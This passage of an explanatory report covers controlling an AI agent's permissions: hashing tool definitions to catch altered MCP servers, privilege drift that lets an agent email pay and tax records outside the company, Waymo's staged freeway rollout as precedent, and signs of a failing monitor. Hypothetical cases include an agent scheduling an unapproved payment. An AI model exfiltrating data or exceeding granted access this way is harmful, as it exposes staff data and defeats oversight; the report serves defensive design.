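When 5 percent of servers could be rechecked, choosing those that had changed most often in the past caught only about 20 percent of the known servers whose descriptions changed. Bharti recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, for each approved description. A changed hash triggers a recheck, and periodic sweeps of the whole registry find new servers.

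The company can apply the same idea to the tool definitions its model receives. The enforcement layer would store a hash of each tool's name, description and input format, and block the tool if the hash changed. This check takes almost no compute, but it would miss a provider who changed the code behind a tool and left its definition alone, a case *MCP-38* also lists. The company can pin the version of tools it runs itself. For tools on someone else's server, it needs to limit the data it sends in a way that doesn't depend on how the server behaves.

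### Permissions that build up

Even if every single addition passes its review, an agent can end up with far more permissions than anyone intended. Wagner (2026), in *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems*, retells a fictional example by Ken Huang, a writer on AI security. A company launches an agent to write quarterly audit reports. It can read the year's finance records, read cloud-computing costs and write a summary. The developers then add one permission a month:

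| Month | Permission added | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read staff pay | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Read from an outside tax-filing service | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Send email | 5 | 10 |

Each added permission looks reasonable, but after three months the agent can email pay and tax records outside the company. A closure check on all six permissions would detect this if the rules covered confidential data and outgoing mail.

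An old estimate becomes too low because each added tool creates more new combinations than the one before. The first addition brought 6 new pairs and triples, and the third brought 15. A manager who budgeted for the third based on the hours spent on the first would have allowed less than half the time needed for combination analysis, even if the tools were equally simple.

One remedy is to give each permission an expiry date and require its owner to show that the agent's original purpose still justifies renewing it. In month 3, this rule might have led the company to ask whether a report on quarterly spending still needed individual pay records. Removing access to them would take less work than analysing everything they could be combined with.

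### A precedent: driverless cars on freeways

A company can also limit the damage from a wrong estimate by widening permissions in stages, as Waymo did when it extended its driverless taxi service to freeways.

Waymo's employees could take driverless freeway trips around Phoenix from January 2024 (Waymo, 2024). A year later, Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles, again only to employees (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In November 2025, some paying riders got access in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The testing with employees and guests lasted more than a year, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025).

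Most of the evidence Waymo gave the public described its effort. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of miles on freeways, testing, and work with safety officials, but gives no failure rate. Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports* reports that Waymo staged hazards such as an overturned car on a closed course, replayed events in simulation with small changes, and crashed one of the car's two computers to see whether the other would drive to an exit.

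*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve internal criteria that Waymo applies before a release, including predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. Waymo sets the targets before each review, but the paper doesn't publish them. An approval sets the driving conditions, the pace of the rollout, the maximum number of miles and how those miles are split between cities. A separate review checks that the support staff are ready for an expansion such as driving on freeways.

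According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo repeats its analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle. Some earlier material can be reused. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how testers keep scenarios from earlier releases, write new ones when driving conditions change, and run the new software through the whole set. Favarò and colleagues also allow data from earlier versions where it is still relevant, with less confidence if the software has changed a lot. An agent's owner can also keep the test cases and rerun them when a tool is added.

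Monitoring found a problem five months after the launch. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, includes Waymo's chronology. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software to recognise construction zones better, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

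The same kind of failure happened again in November, when three cars entered a closed section of a Bay Area freeway and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state cited repeated entries into construction zones despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, though its cars kept running on ordinary streets. Potter says in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways.

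The stages let Waymo withdraw from freeways within a day without shutting down the rest of its service. But its criteria for returning to them were evidently too weak, because the software fix did not stop the failure it was meant to prevent.

This could not have shown up in Waymo's overall safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not count as crashes. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that the software keeps changing, which makes old miles weaker evidence about the current version.

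Distance driven is a poor measure of evidence about a rare situation. Rules that California approved in April 2026 require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure would support a limit of only about one failure in 17,000 miles. For construction zones, the number of closures the cars met and handled correctly is a more useful measure.

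### Widening the assistant's permissions in stages

For the calendar, the managers could set out the stages in advance:

1. **Entry criteria.** The closure contains no forbidden outcome, the solver confirms the mail and payment limits, and the assistant completes 3,000 clean runs.
2. **Limited trial.** For a month, the assistant reads one volunteer's calendar, and a clerk approves every email before it goes out.
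3. **Wider use.** The assistant reads the whole department's calendars. The clerk checks a sample of emails, and the enforcement layer caps the number of calendar requests per day.
4. **Withdrawal.** Any private appointment in an outgoing email leads the company to switch off the calendar, while payments continue.
5. **Return.** The assistant has to handle the situation that caused the failure correctly in new trials, whose number the managers fixed beforehand.

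If the assistant sends 300 emails during the limited trial and the clerk spends two minutes on each, the trial adds ten hours to the calendar's 26. It cannot replace the 3,000 runs, because 300 clean emails support only a limit of 1 percent. The trial is meant to expose the assistant to situations the testers did not think of.

The company can start by running Python in the closed sandbox. If staff then need data from an outside service, the company can open that one address and estimate only the work it adds. It may find that two or three addresses are enough, and that programs only need to download from them. The clerk would then have far fewer programs to read than estimated for open network access.

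### Signs that an estimate has failed

Even if the estimate was sound, some real runs will use a sequence of tool calls that never occurred in the trials. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, predicts how many. If 30 of the 3,000 trial runs used a sequence that occurred only once, about 1 percent of real runs (30/3,000) should use a new one. If 5 percent do, the test tasks did not resemble the real ones, and the 3,000 clean runs do not support the limit. Even one new sequence can matter, for example if the assistant reads a calendar and then schedules a payment that is not on any invoice.

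A rise in blocked calls and requests for exceptions suggests that the policy does not fit the job. The four or six hours set aside for writing it will then recur every month. Frequent changes to tool definitions also make the trials recurring work, since each change requires another 3,000 runs.

The review queue is easy to monitor. A clerk with 90 minutes a day can read 18 programs at five minutes each. If the assistant writes 20 a day instead of the expected 15, the backlog grows by two a day and reaches 40 after 20 working days. The managers should also watch the time per review, because a clerk under pressure can clear the backlog by spending one minute on each program instead of five.
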